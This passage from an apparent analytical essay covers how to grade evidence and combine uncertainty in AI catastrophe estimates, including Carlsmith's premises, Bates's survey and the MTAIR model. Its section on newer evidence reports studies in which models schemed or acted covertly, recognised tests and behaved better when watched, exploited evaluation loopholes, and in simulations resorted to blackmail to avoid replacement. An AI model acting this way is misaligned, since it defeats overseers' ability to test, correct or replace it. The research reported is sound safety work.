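Reviewers can also add levels, usually to observational evidence, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it. Indirectness is the usual problem with AI evidence, because experiments use present systems as stand-ins for systems that nobody has built.

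In environmental assessment, some modellers use NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed for numbers that feed into policy. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Pedigree describes how people arrived at a number, and assessors score it from 0 to 4 on several criteria. A common version of the matrix looks like this:

| Score | Proxy (how close the measured thing is to the thing in question) | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
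|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Large sample of direct measurements | Best available practice | Checked against independent measurements of the same quantity |
| 3 | Good fit | Small sample of direct measurements | Reliable and commonly accepted | Checked against independent measurements of a closely related quantity |
| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, with limited consensus on reliability | Checked against measurements that are not independent |
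| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guesses | Preliminary, with unknown reliability | Weak and indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

Assessors often average the four scores into one figure, which can mislead. An estimate with two 4s and two 0s has the same average as one with four 2s, though the first may come from measuring the wrong thing very carefully. Reporting all four scores avoids this problem.

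Intelligence analysts separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgement. The US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), forbids them to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. In US National Intelligence Estimates, high confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question permits a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources. In January 2025, for example, the CIA judged with low confidence that a research-related origin of the Covid-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one.

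Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), argue that a single confidence level mixes the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far the judgement would shift in response to new information. One label can't cover all three, because an analyst with reliable evidence may still expect a decisive report next week.

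### Agreement between graders

A grade is useful to strangers only if another competent person would have given roughly the same one. Mustafa and colleagues tested this for GRADE in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (2013). Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the group behind GRADE each rated the evidence for 16 medical outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE's written criteria for raising and lowering the grade. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of students scored 0.31 by impression and 0.66 with the criteria, while pairs of members scored 0.27 and 0.72. The criteria therefore improved agreement far more than experience alone did. Discussing the ratings in pairs to reach a consensus did not improve it further.

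These raters had trials to examine, with sample sizes and results. In 2013, Berkman and colleagues tested a related system and found that agreement between raters depended on how complex the evidence was. Graders of AI risk arguments have much less to count, so they will probably agree less.

Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the IPCC's uncertainty framework has stayed the same since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat. It proposes basing them on systematic reviews, which collect the studies on a question by a stated method. Few questions in AI risk have enough studies for that, but an assessor can at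 least write down the grading criteria first, ask a second person to grade independently, and publish both grades where they differ.

### Evidence logs and ratings in AI risk work

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies a method from nuclear power and aerospace to AI systems. Assessors describe a path from a feature of a system to a harm, then estimate the likelihood of its steps. One example multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. This decomposed estimate has the same form as Carlsmith's.

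For each path, assessors log the quality and relevance of the evidence, their main assumptions and the reasons for them, known uncertainties and possible biases, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption changed. A reader could use the log to grade every step. But the tool's table sets the final risk level using only severity and likelihood. Two paths with equal severity and likelihood get the same level, even if repeated tests support one and a guess supports the other, so a reader has to go back to the log to tell them apart.

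Other rules make the log more important. When team members disagree substantially, they compare their reasons, and the assessment then uses the highest remaining estimate. This guards against underestimating a danger, but it also lets a high estimate override a lower one that has better support. Likelihoods go into wide bands, and the highest band, from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, would include both 10% and 40% for premise 3. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands to avoid false precision, which is sensible for rare events but hides most of the disagreement about Carlsmith's premises. At publication, the tool was an early version in initial user testing, so there was little evidence on how consistently people would use it.

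The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers a much wider range of risks and describes the support for them in ordinary language. It describes the evidence base as "uneven", with robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Sections also list gaps in the evidence. Ordinary language can separate findings that a single grade would merge. For instance, criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. However, ordinary language is harder to compare across risks, because a reader can't tell whether "documented" in one chapter means stronger evidence than "growing evidence" in another.

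A rating from risk science would make such comparisons easier. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend that assessors rate the knowledge behind their probabilities as strong, moderate or weak, using criteria from Flage and Aven (2009). Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and people understand the phenomenon well enough to predict it. It is weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails. In the studies of AI hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of results came without any estimate of variability, even though variability is one of the easier parts of uncertainty to report.

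### Grades for Carlsmith's premises

Scales made for measured quantities do not separate Carlsmith's premises very well. A medical reviewer would rate all six as very low, and knowledge of all six would be weak on Flage and Aven's criteria. On the NUSAP matrix, validation would be close to 0 throughout, because nobody can check a claim about a first-ever catastrophe against earlier ones. An assessor needs a scale with more room near the bottom, such as this one:

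- **Strong:** repeated direct measurement, or a model that has made successful predictions about the same kind of event.
- **Moderate:** worked-out models or several forecasts that use relevant data, even if the data are indirect.
- **Weak:** developed arguments and analogies, with little data on the claim itself.
- **Very weak:** a brief argument or an opinion.

The table grades the reasons Carlsmith gave in 2021. Each grade concerns the conditional claim, so the grade for premise 5 covers the evidence on what would follow a trillion dollars of damage, not the evidence that such damage will occur.

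| Premise and credence | Main support | Grade | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable, 65% | Forecasts and investigations outside the report | Moderate | A record of how well the forecasting methods have done |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them, 80% | Argument that many tasks need planning | Weak | Data on whether customers choose such systems over narrow tools |
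| 3. Safe versions much harder to build, 40% | Long argument about training and testing | Weak | Safety results that hold when a system cannot tell it is in a test |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking, 65% | Weighing of incentives and precautions | Weak | A record of how developers respond to serious warnings |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment, 40% | Argument, with a few historical comparisons | Weak | Detailed studies of how societies regain control after large failures |
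| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, 95% | Brief moral argument | Very weak | Arguments that survive criticism from people who expect AI to create a good future |

The grade for premise 1 depends on work that Carlsmith's report cites, including Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when advanced AI might arrive and Carlsmith's own study of how much computing power would match the human brain. The grade would be much lower if it were based only on the reasons given in Carlsmith's report.

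Carlsmith has a little historical evidence on premise 5. He mentions that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have largely avoided human cloning. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. That is far more than the damage in premise 4, yet humanity kept control of its future. The comparison is weak, though, because a virus doesn't plan against the people fighting it. Another grader might put premise 5 at the bottom of the scale, or move premise 2 up a level.

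A low grade is not a criticism of Carlsmith's work. Wilson and colleagues say of knowledge ratings in general that a careful assessment of a question with little data will still rest on weak knowledge, but may be better than a careless one with plenty of data. The grading is possible because Carlsmith is frank about his reasons.

The grades are most informative for premise 6, which has the highest probability and the lowest grade. A reader who saw only "95%" would probably assume that someone had established the point. Carlsmith's chapter acknowledges several ways in which a future under AI control might turn out well. For instance, the AI systems might be conscious and have good lives, or they might share some human goals. He rejects one argument for optimism, that intelligent systems would all come to want what is objectively right, and says he won't examine the question in much depth.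 The 95% may still be correct, but the low grade shows where an hour of criticism might accomplish the most. Before deciding whether to spend that hour, an assessor should also plot the grade against the premise's contribution to the spread in the total estimate.

The other grades are less informative. Four premises are all graded "weak", a label that doesn't show whether the support is a long argument about machine learning or a short one about incentives. A grader should also note the instrumental convergence thesis beside premises 3 and 4, which both rely on it, so that a reader who rejects the thesis knows to lower both grades.

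### Newer evidence on premises 3 and 4

The grades would change if an assessor repeated the exercise with evidence from 2025 and 2026. Premise 2 is the easiest to regrade. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and Bengio and colleagues list several. These products are direct evidence of an incentive to build systems that plan, so they raise both the grade and the credence.

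The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, which supports a lower credence in premise 3 because it suggests that developers can train out much of this behaviour. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and further experiments showed that it behaved better when it thought it was being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

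According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This undercuts Carlsmith's expectation that testing would expose many unsafe systems, so it is a reason to raise the credence in premise 3. It also makes earlier test results somewhat weaker evidence. Suppose an assessor lowers premise 3 from 40% to 35% because of the training result, then returns it to 40% because of the problem with tests. The published number is the same, but it now rests on experiments as well as argument, so the grade could move from weak towards moderate. A strict grader would hold the grade down because experiments on present systems are only indirect evidence about future ones.

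An assessor of premise 4 should count only what the evidence adds to premise 3, which premise 4 takes as given. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, and some of them resorted to blackmail when it was the only way to avoid being replaced or to reach their goals. This adds little evidence for power-seeking once premise 3 is granted, because if unsafe systems are much easier to build than safe ones, some are already expected to exist. An assessor who used the experiment to raise both credences would count much of it twice. The experiment could raise the credence in premise 4 a little, because it shows what such systems do when they have access to a company's email, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the damage would reach a trillion dollars.

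Evidence about how developers behave is more useful here, since Carlsmith's 65% depends heavily on whether they heed warnings. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. Twelve companies also published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI that year, though Bengio and colleagues note that most such efforts are still voluntary. This record is encouraging in that companies took precautions before any disaster, but worrying in that they went ahead while still unsure. It puts more evidence behind premise 4 but gives no clear reason to move the estimate from 65%. The growing evidence of criminals using AI in cyberattacks is stronger still, but it concerns people misusing AI, so it belongs to a different estimate.

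### Combining the grades

An assessor who has graded six components will be asked for one overall grade. Using the weakest component's grade, a popular choice, can mislead because that component may have little effect on the total. This rule would make Carlsmith's estimate "very weak" because of premise 6, but lowering premise 6 to 90%, the bottom of its illustrative range, only reduces the total from 5.1% to 4.9%. Premise 3 has a better grade, yet varying it across its range moves the total from 1.3% to 9.0%. Premise 6 would have to fall to about 24% to reduce the total as much as the low end of premise 3 does. GRADE's weakest-link rule is safer because it only covers outcomes that are critical to the decision. Reviewers give the overall evidence the lowest grade among those outcomes, so poor evidence about a minor outcome does not affect the overall grade.

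The weakest-link rule fails more completely when one component is both very small and well supported. Suppose thorough tests show at most a 1% chance that a system has an ability that a catastrophe requires. The product then cannot exceed 1%, and this limit has strong support even if every other component's grade is very weak. Wisakanto and colleagues allow this kind of reasoning by letting assessors lower a scenario's likelihood because the system lacks an ability the scenario requires.

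Agreement among experts causes a different problem, because it is easy to count as evidence even when the experts did not reach their views independently. Agreement among climate researchers is evidence for a result when they have checked it with separate instruments and models, but ten people who agree because they read the same argument add no evidence beyond that argument. Carlsmith says his warning about the worried people he talks to also applies to him, because he chose to work on the subject. The IPCC's guidance warns its authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. An assessor who reports agreement should therefore state how the experts were chosen and whether they answered before hearing one another's views. The estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report are a useful check on any impression of consensus, since they ranged from about 0.00002%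 to more than 77%.

Multiplying the grades does not work either. If "moderate" counts as 0.75, six moderate components multiply to 0.18 and three multiply to 0.42. Someone could more than double the score by merging components in pairs, without adding any evidence. The 0.75 is also arbitrary, because the grades have an order but no defined distances between them.

Life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal, has a more reasonable way to turn grades into numbers. Analysts score each input's data for reliability, completeness and how closely their time, place and technology match those being studied. They then widen the distribution around each input, more so for poorer data, and carry the spread through to the total. However, the factors that convert scores into spread originally came from expert judgement, and an assessor of AI risk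 who wanted similar factors would have to start by guessing them.

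## Giving each component a distribution and multiplying

An assessor of AI risk can choose a second-order distribution for each component directly, without the data-quality scores that life-cycle analysts use. The 40% for premise 3 might become a uniform distribution from 10% to 70%, which treats every value in that range as equally likely. Analysts usually combine such distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value at random for each component, multiplies the six values, and repeats this thousands of times to build a distribution of overall risk estimates.

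The result looks much more informative than "5.1%", but its meaning depends on what the distribution around each component describes, which assessors often don't specify.

### Opinions, future views and frequencies

If the range for premise 3 describes the opinions of experts, it supports claims about those experts, for instance that a quarter of them give the premise a probability below 25%. A different panel would give a different spread.

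The range can instead describe where one assessor's credence might end up after more thought or evidence. It then supports a claim about learning, such as a one-in-four chance that a year of research would bring the assessor below 25%. On this reading, the average of the possible future credences must equal the present one, because an assessor who expected to end up at 30% on average would have no reason to say 40% today.

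Sometimes the uncertainty is also about an objective frequency, such as the share of AI systems built in a certain way that turn out to be dangerous. Suppose ten developers each release one system, and each system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose the rate is unknown but equally likely to be 0% or 20% for all ten systems. The average rate is still 10%, but the chance of at least one disaster falls to ½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%, because there is an even chance that the rate is 0% and all ten systems are safe.

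With only one system, the chance of disaster is 10% in both cases. The probability of a single event is

P(event) = P(value 1) × value 1 + P(value 2) × value 2 + …

which is the mean of the second-order distribution. The spread around the mean drops out. Carlsmith asks about a single event, a catastrophe by 2070, so anyone who has a distribution over its probability and needs one number should use the mean. Expert opinions require an extra step, since the reader has to decide how to turn many people's numbers into one. A reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right number should again take the mean, but there are other rules for pooling opinions.

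Different meanings of a second-order distribution are easy to confuse. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive computer model. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes the model, first presents its second-order distribution as the variation among experts. Later it describes such a distribution as a person's uncertainty about their own beliefs, and as a sign of how much those beliefs would respond to new information. Users can put the spread of the experts' answers around their own, but the amount by which experts disagree may differ from the amount by which any one person would change their answer on reflection.

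### The mean of a product

Once the distributions have a meaning, the assessor can multiply them. The mean of the product depends on whether the components tend to be high or low together, which statisticians measure by their covariance. If E[x] stands for the mean of x, the covariance of x and y is

cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x]) × (y − E[y])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[xy] − E[x]E[y] − E[x]E[y] + E[x]E[y]. Two of the terms cancel, and rearranging the rest gives

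E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

If x and y are independent, their covariance is zero, so the mean of the product is the product of the means. The same holds for six components if they are all independent of one another.

Suppose each illustrative range is a uniform distribution and all six are independent. The simulated totals can range from 0.14% to 30%, but their mean is 5.1%, exactly what Carlsmith's own figures give. The median is lower, at about 4.2%, and so is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), at 4.0%.

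These summaries are lower because low draws change a product by a larger factor than high ones do. Lowering premise 3 from 40% to 10% divides the total by 4, while raising it by the same amount, to 70%, multiplies the total by only 1.75. About 60% of the totals therefore fall below the mean, and a smaller number of high totals balance them.

The mean of the product changes when the components are not independent. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared, divided by 12, so premises 3 and 5 each have a variance of 0.6² ÷ 12, or 0.03. If the two premises always rise and fall together, their covariance is also 0.03, and the mean of their product is 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19.

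| How the six components move | Mean total |
|---|---|
| All independent | 5.1% |
| Premises 3 and 5 always move in opposite directions | 4.2% |
| Premises 3 and 5 always move together | 6.1% |
| All six always move together | 8.4% |

The right row depends on how the assessor chose the numbers. Suppose premises 3 and 5 share a hidden cause, such as AI abilities growing faster than anyone can study them. Learning that premise 3 is true makes that cause more likely, so the credence in premise 5 should rise. With ranges that move together, it rises from 40% to 47.5% (0.19 ÷ 0.40). Replacing 40% with 47.5% in Carlsmith's chain gives 6.1%, the same answer as the covariance formula.

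The covariance term therefore makes the same correction as proper conditioning. If Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 already accounts for what premise 3 being true would reveal, his total should stay at 5.1%, and adding a covariance would count the link twice. The higher figures apply to an assessor who chose the six numbers separately and only later noticed that they share causes.

### A method from the search for aliens

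The best-known use of distributions on Carlsmith's argument borrows a method from astronomy. The Fermi paradox is that nobody has found any sign of intelligent life elsewhere, even though our galaxy has so many stars that such life should have arisen many times. The Drake equation, the usual way to estimate the number of detectable civilisations, multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long such civilisations last.

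Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single number for each factor. They illustrated this with nine invented factors whose product is the chance of intelligent life at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. If we replace each one by its average, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21.45% of the time. It isn't very unusual for several factors to be low at once, and the product is then so small that even a galaxy of 100 billion stars may have no intelligent life.

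They then applied the idea to published estimates of the real factors. For each factor they picked one of the published values at random, multiplied the seven, and repeated this many times. The mean of these synthetic estimates was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% were below one. Someone who took the whole literature seriously should therefore put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at about one in three, even though most of the literature's estimates imply many other civilisations.

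### Bates's survey and simulation

Bates applied the same method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which also appeared under the pseudonym Froolow. The essay was one of two to win a third prize in Open Philanthropy's contest for challenges to its views on AI. Schukraft (2023) noted in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

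Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises with some changes. They were conditional on someone inventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, and had no deadline. Bates also added a step to exclude catastrophes that people order an AI to cause.

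| Step, given the earlier ones | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
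| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked for the total directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The experts' higher total comes almost entirely from the fifth step, whether people could stop an AI that was already doing damage. Their other averages are close to those of the whole group.

The averages in the table are geometric means of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. The geometric mean of 1 and 9 is 3, which converts back to 75%, while the ordinary mean of 50% and 90% is 70%. Unlike the ordinary mean, the geometric mean of odds treats the difference between 99% and 99.9% as large.

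Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer to the first question, another random respondent's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of odds across the products was 1.6%, the essay's headline figure. About half of the products were below 3%, and around one in 20 was 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

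The pattern persisted when Bates changed the inputs. With only the experts' answers, or with adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and the reviewers of his report, between 35% and 40% of the simulated totals were below 3%. The pattern disappeared when the inputs were Carlsmith's own figures, varied by at most 1%, as expected if wide disagreement about the components causes it.

### Why 18.7% became 1.6%

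Uncertainty had almost no effect on the mean, although the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% makes it look as if uncertainty removed nine-tenths of the risk. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 simulated totals was 9.65%. Multiplying the ordinary means of the answers to the six questions, without any simulation, gives 9.74%. The two figures nearly match, as the covariance formula implies, because the simulation drew each answer independently.

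The drop therefore comes from two changes of average. The 18.7% is a product of geometric means, and using ordinary means for the six steps lowers it to 9.7%. Switching from the ordinary mean of the simulated totals to the geometric mean of their odds lowers it again, to 1.6%. If the simulated totals are possible worlds, 1.6% can't be the chance of catastrophe, because about 5% of those worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and they alone contribute at least about 2.5 percentage points.

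Readers argued about this in comments on the essay, and again when it won the prize. Commenting on Schukraft's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman said the headline figure should have been the mean, 9.7%. Ted Sanders at first called the geometric mean "a sleight of hand" that produced a lower number without new information. After rereading the essay, Sanders accepted that its purpose was to combine survey answers, but still objected that a single answer of 0% would make the whole result zero. Bates had avoided this problem by changing answers of 0% to 1%.

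Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds, arguing that it has done better than other methods at combining forecasts of complex events. Sevilla added that the ordinary mean has the opposite weakness, because if one expert in ten gives a very high number, the average can't be less than a tenth of it, however low the others go. Sevilla thought anyone who gave a zero was not taking the question seriously, and suggested limiting extreme answers before combining them.

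The track record supports pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, although it comes from questions whose answers eventually became known. It doesn't support using the geometric mean across possible worlds. Suppose a player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and a player who relied on it would turn down bets that make money on average.

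Bates treated the simulated totals both as opinions and as possible states of the world. The geometric mean is justified only if they are opinions being pooled. But to conclude from them that we probably live in a low-risk world, Bates had to treat them as possible states of the world, and in that case the chance of catastrophe is their ordinary mean. Bates acknowledged that the 1.6% describes what a community believes, and put more weight on the shape of the distribution than on any average. The shape has the same problem, because even though half of the synthetic opinions are below 3%, it doesn't follow that there is a 50% chance the world is that safe.

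Sevilla considered a different mistake more serious. Drawing each answer from a different respondent assumes that someone's answer to one question is unrelated to that person's answer to the next. In fact, people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about others, and shuffling the answers breaks up the consistently pessimistic sets that produce the highest totals. Sevilla would have calculated each respondent's own total first and then pooled the totals. The survey data allow a comparison, though missing answers make it approximate:

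| How the answers are combined | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a random respondent | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Shuffling the answers nearly halves the ordinary mean, so the covariance is substantial in this survey. But the choice of average matters much more, changing the result by a factor of six or more in both rows. Sevilla's preferred procedure gives 2.3%, close to the original headline estimate.

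### Reversing the chain

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reproduces Bates's effect and explains why it doesn't mean the world is safer. The MTAIR model puts a distribution around each of Carlsmith's six figures, using a bell curve on the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every value between 0% and 100%. Users can increase the spread of all six together. With no spread, the product is Carlsmith's 5%. As the spread grows, the median product falls to about 0.75%, and would keep falling with more spread, while the mean hardly changes.

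The mean moves slightly because the model keeps each component's median fixed when it widens the distributions, and a wide bell curve in log-odds pulls the mean towards 50%. Four of Carlsmith's six figures are above 50%, so their means fall. When the modellers kept the means fixed instead, the mean total did not move.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a 50% chance, so the risk is 25%. If each step is instead equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is 9%. If the median were the right measure of risk, we could therefore make the world safer by knowing less about each step. The article calls this a paradox and shows that the effect can also go in the other direction.

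Now suppose instead that survival requires two steps, again with a 50% chance each. The chance of survival is 25% and the risk is 75%. With the same uncertainty about each step, the chance of survival is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the risk is 99%, 91%, 91% or 19%. The mean risk is still 75%, but the median has risen to 91%. Judged by the median, uncertainty seems to make catastrophe less likely when catastrophe requires several steps and more likely when survival does, but it doesn't change the mean in either case.

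Reversing the effect requires a chain with a different structure, like the one Soares proposed, in which several things must all go right. Rewording Carlsmith's premises as negatives would not reverse it, because the total would still be the product of the same six probabilities. Bates's result therefore depends on Carlsmith's choice of a chain of failures as well as on how uncertain people are. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* treats the choice between the two kinds of chain as a separate uncertainty.

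The article goes too far in claiming that the median of a product falls as uncertainty grows, whatever the shape of the distributions. Suppose six components each have a mean of 95%, but the assessor thinks each is either certainly true or certainly false. The product of the means is 74%, which is also the chance that all six are true. The median product is therefore 100%, higher than the 74% it would be without uncertainty. The median usually falls with distributions like those in the illustrative ranges, but the stability of the mean is the more general result.

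Independent draws can also misdescribe a group of experts. When the model uses the spread among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, half of one resulting distribution is below 1%. This is described in the article as a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%, but the article also gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%. Like Bates's simulation, the model draws the six components separately, so it produces many combinations that no reviewer gave.

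### Why the result about aliens survives

The two calculations have the same form, but one gives a real result and the other an illusion because they are used for different kinds of question. In the example with nine factors, the expected number of stars with intelligent life is the mean of the product, which is 100 whether or not the factors are uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues were asking about the chance that the number is zero, which does depend on the spread.

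If we are sure that the average number of civilisations in a galaxy like ours is 100, an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If the average is equally likely to be 0 or 200, we still expect 100 overall, but there is a 50% chance that the galaxy is empty. The same unknown factors apply to every star, so if life is extremely unlikely to arise around one, it is extremely unlikely to arise around any of them.

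With a single star, the chance of intelligent life would be one in a billion under both methods. Carlsmith's question is like the single-star case because there is one future, and a catastrophe either happens in it or doesn't. The answer is the mean of the distribution, regardless of its spread.

Parts of an AI risk estimate can still resemble the galaxy example. Premise 4 covers every deployed system, and an assessor might calculate its probability from the chance that any one system causes a disaster. Uncertainty about that chance would then affect the result, as it did for the ten developers. But Carlsmith's 65% is already the chance that some deployed systems do enormous damage, so putting a distribution around it and taking the mean gives 65% again.

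The uncertainties here are also much smaller than in the astronomy case. Sandberg and colleagues use an uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. The widest of the illustrative ranges, from 10% to 70%, covers less than one order of magnitude. Even for a question where spread matters, six components like these could not produce an effect on the scale of the one in astronomy.

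### What the distribution tells a decision-maker

Someone who must make a single decision now needs only the mean, provided the decision's costs and benefits depend only on whether the catastrophe happens. The rest of the distribution is useful when there is time to learn more before deciding. Suppose again that a government is weighing a costly safeguard, which is worth its cost if the risk is above 5%. The mean of the simulated totals is 5.1%, so if the government had to decide today, it would adopt the safeguard. But nearly 60% of the totals are below 5%, so research that revealed the right value in time would probably lead the government to drop the safeguard. If the threshold were 1%, there would be much less reason to wait, because only about one in twenty totals is below that.

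Bates recommends that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low and prepare a separate strategy for each case. Funders would need a spread of possible future views to judge how much there is to learn, because experts can go on disagreeing after years of research. Even this spread overstates the benefit of research if it covers everything the assessor might ever find out and the decision is due next year.

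A distribution also doesn't show whether anyone can influence the outcome. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99% because alignment is either very easy or close to impossible. Work on alignment would then make little difference. But suppose the risk is 1% if governments keep the most dangerous systems away from careless developers and 99% if they don't. The distribution is the same, but work on policy could be extremely valuable. A graph of the totals should therefore come with an explanation of what separates the high totals from the low. Sensitivity analysis can also show how much of the spread each component produces.

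In the simulation with the illustrative ranges, roughly one total in ten is above 10%, and these totals contribute about a quarter of the mean. For a disaster as large as the one Carlsmith describes, they are a large part of the reason to act, but a reader who saw only the median of 4.2% might dismiss them.

All these figures also depend on the shape of the distributions. The uniform shape is convenient, but nothing in Carlsmith's reasoning favours it. Another common choice, the log-uniform distribution, makes a value between 10% and 20% as likely as one between 20% and 40%, because both intervals represent a doubling. Using it for premises 3 and 5 over the same ranges lowers the mean of each from 40% to 31% and the mean total from 5.1% to 3.1%. An assessor can reject that shape if they are confident that 40% is the right mean, but if they know only the ends of the range, they have no such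 reason and might do better to report an interval without a distribution.

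## Using intervals instead of single probabilities

An assessor who can defend only the ends of a range can report them as an imprecise probability, such as 10% to 70% for premise 3, without claiming that 40% is more likely to be right than 15%. The assessor then doesn't have to invent the shape of a distribution, as a simulation would require. But an interval has no mean, so the assessor loses the usual basis for a decision.

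### Lower and upper probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an imprecise belief as a committee whose members each have an exact probability for every claim but disagree with each other. A claim's lower probability is the lowest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. No member counts for more than another. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set of probabilities a credal set. He thought people can know their own minds perfectly well and still conclude that the evidence doesn't justify picking one number.

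In his 1991 book on statistical reasoning, which popularized the term "imprecise probability", Peter Walley interprets the ends of an interval as buying and selling prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if premise 3 is true. An assessor with a credence of exactly 40% would buy it below $40 and sell it above $40. An assessor with an interval of 10% to 70% would buy it below $10 and sell it above $70, and could decline to trade at any price in between.

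A second-order distribution over the same range specifies much more than the interval does. For example, a uniform distribution from 10% to 70% has a mean of 40% and gives a one-in-six chance to values between 10% and 20%, neither of which the interval implies. A uniform distribution also depends on the scale the assessor uses. If it is uniform over probabilities from 10% to 70%, it is not uniform over the corresponding odds, from 1:9 to 7:3, whereas the interval covers the same values on either scale.

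### Multiplying the intervals

Multiplying the low ends of the six illustrative ranges gives 0.14%, and multiplying the high ends gives 30%, the same limits as in the simulation. Wilson and colleagues suggest explaining such numbers with coin flips. For example, a range of 25% to 50% runs from the chance of getting two heads in a row to the chance of getting heads on a single flip. The product interval runs from slightly less than the chance of nine heads in a row to slightly more than the chance of two in a row.

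These bounds are exact. The product rises whenever any component rises, so it is lowest when all six are at their low ends and highest when all six are at their high ends. Both cases are possible because the components of a chain can take any combination of values. For example, the probability of premise 2 given premise 1 concerns only the futures in which premise 1 is true, so setting it at 70% doesn't limit the probability of premise 1. One committee member can therefore hold all six low values without contradiction, and another can hold all six high ones.

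Combining the low ends of the component intervals gives the low end of the result only when the result rises with every component. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) describes a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal, each with a success probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The chance that it reaches the goal is between 0.36 and 0.81. The chance that it ends up halfway, with one success and one failure, is between 0.18 and 0.48, and is highest when both moves have a success probability of 0.6.

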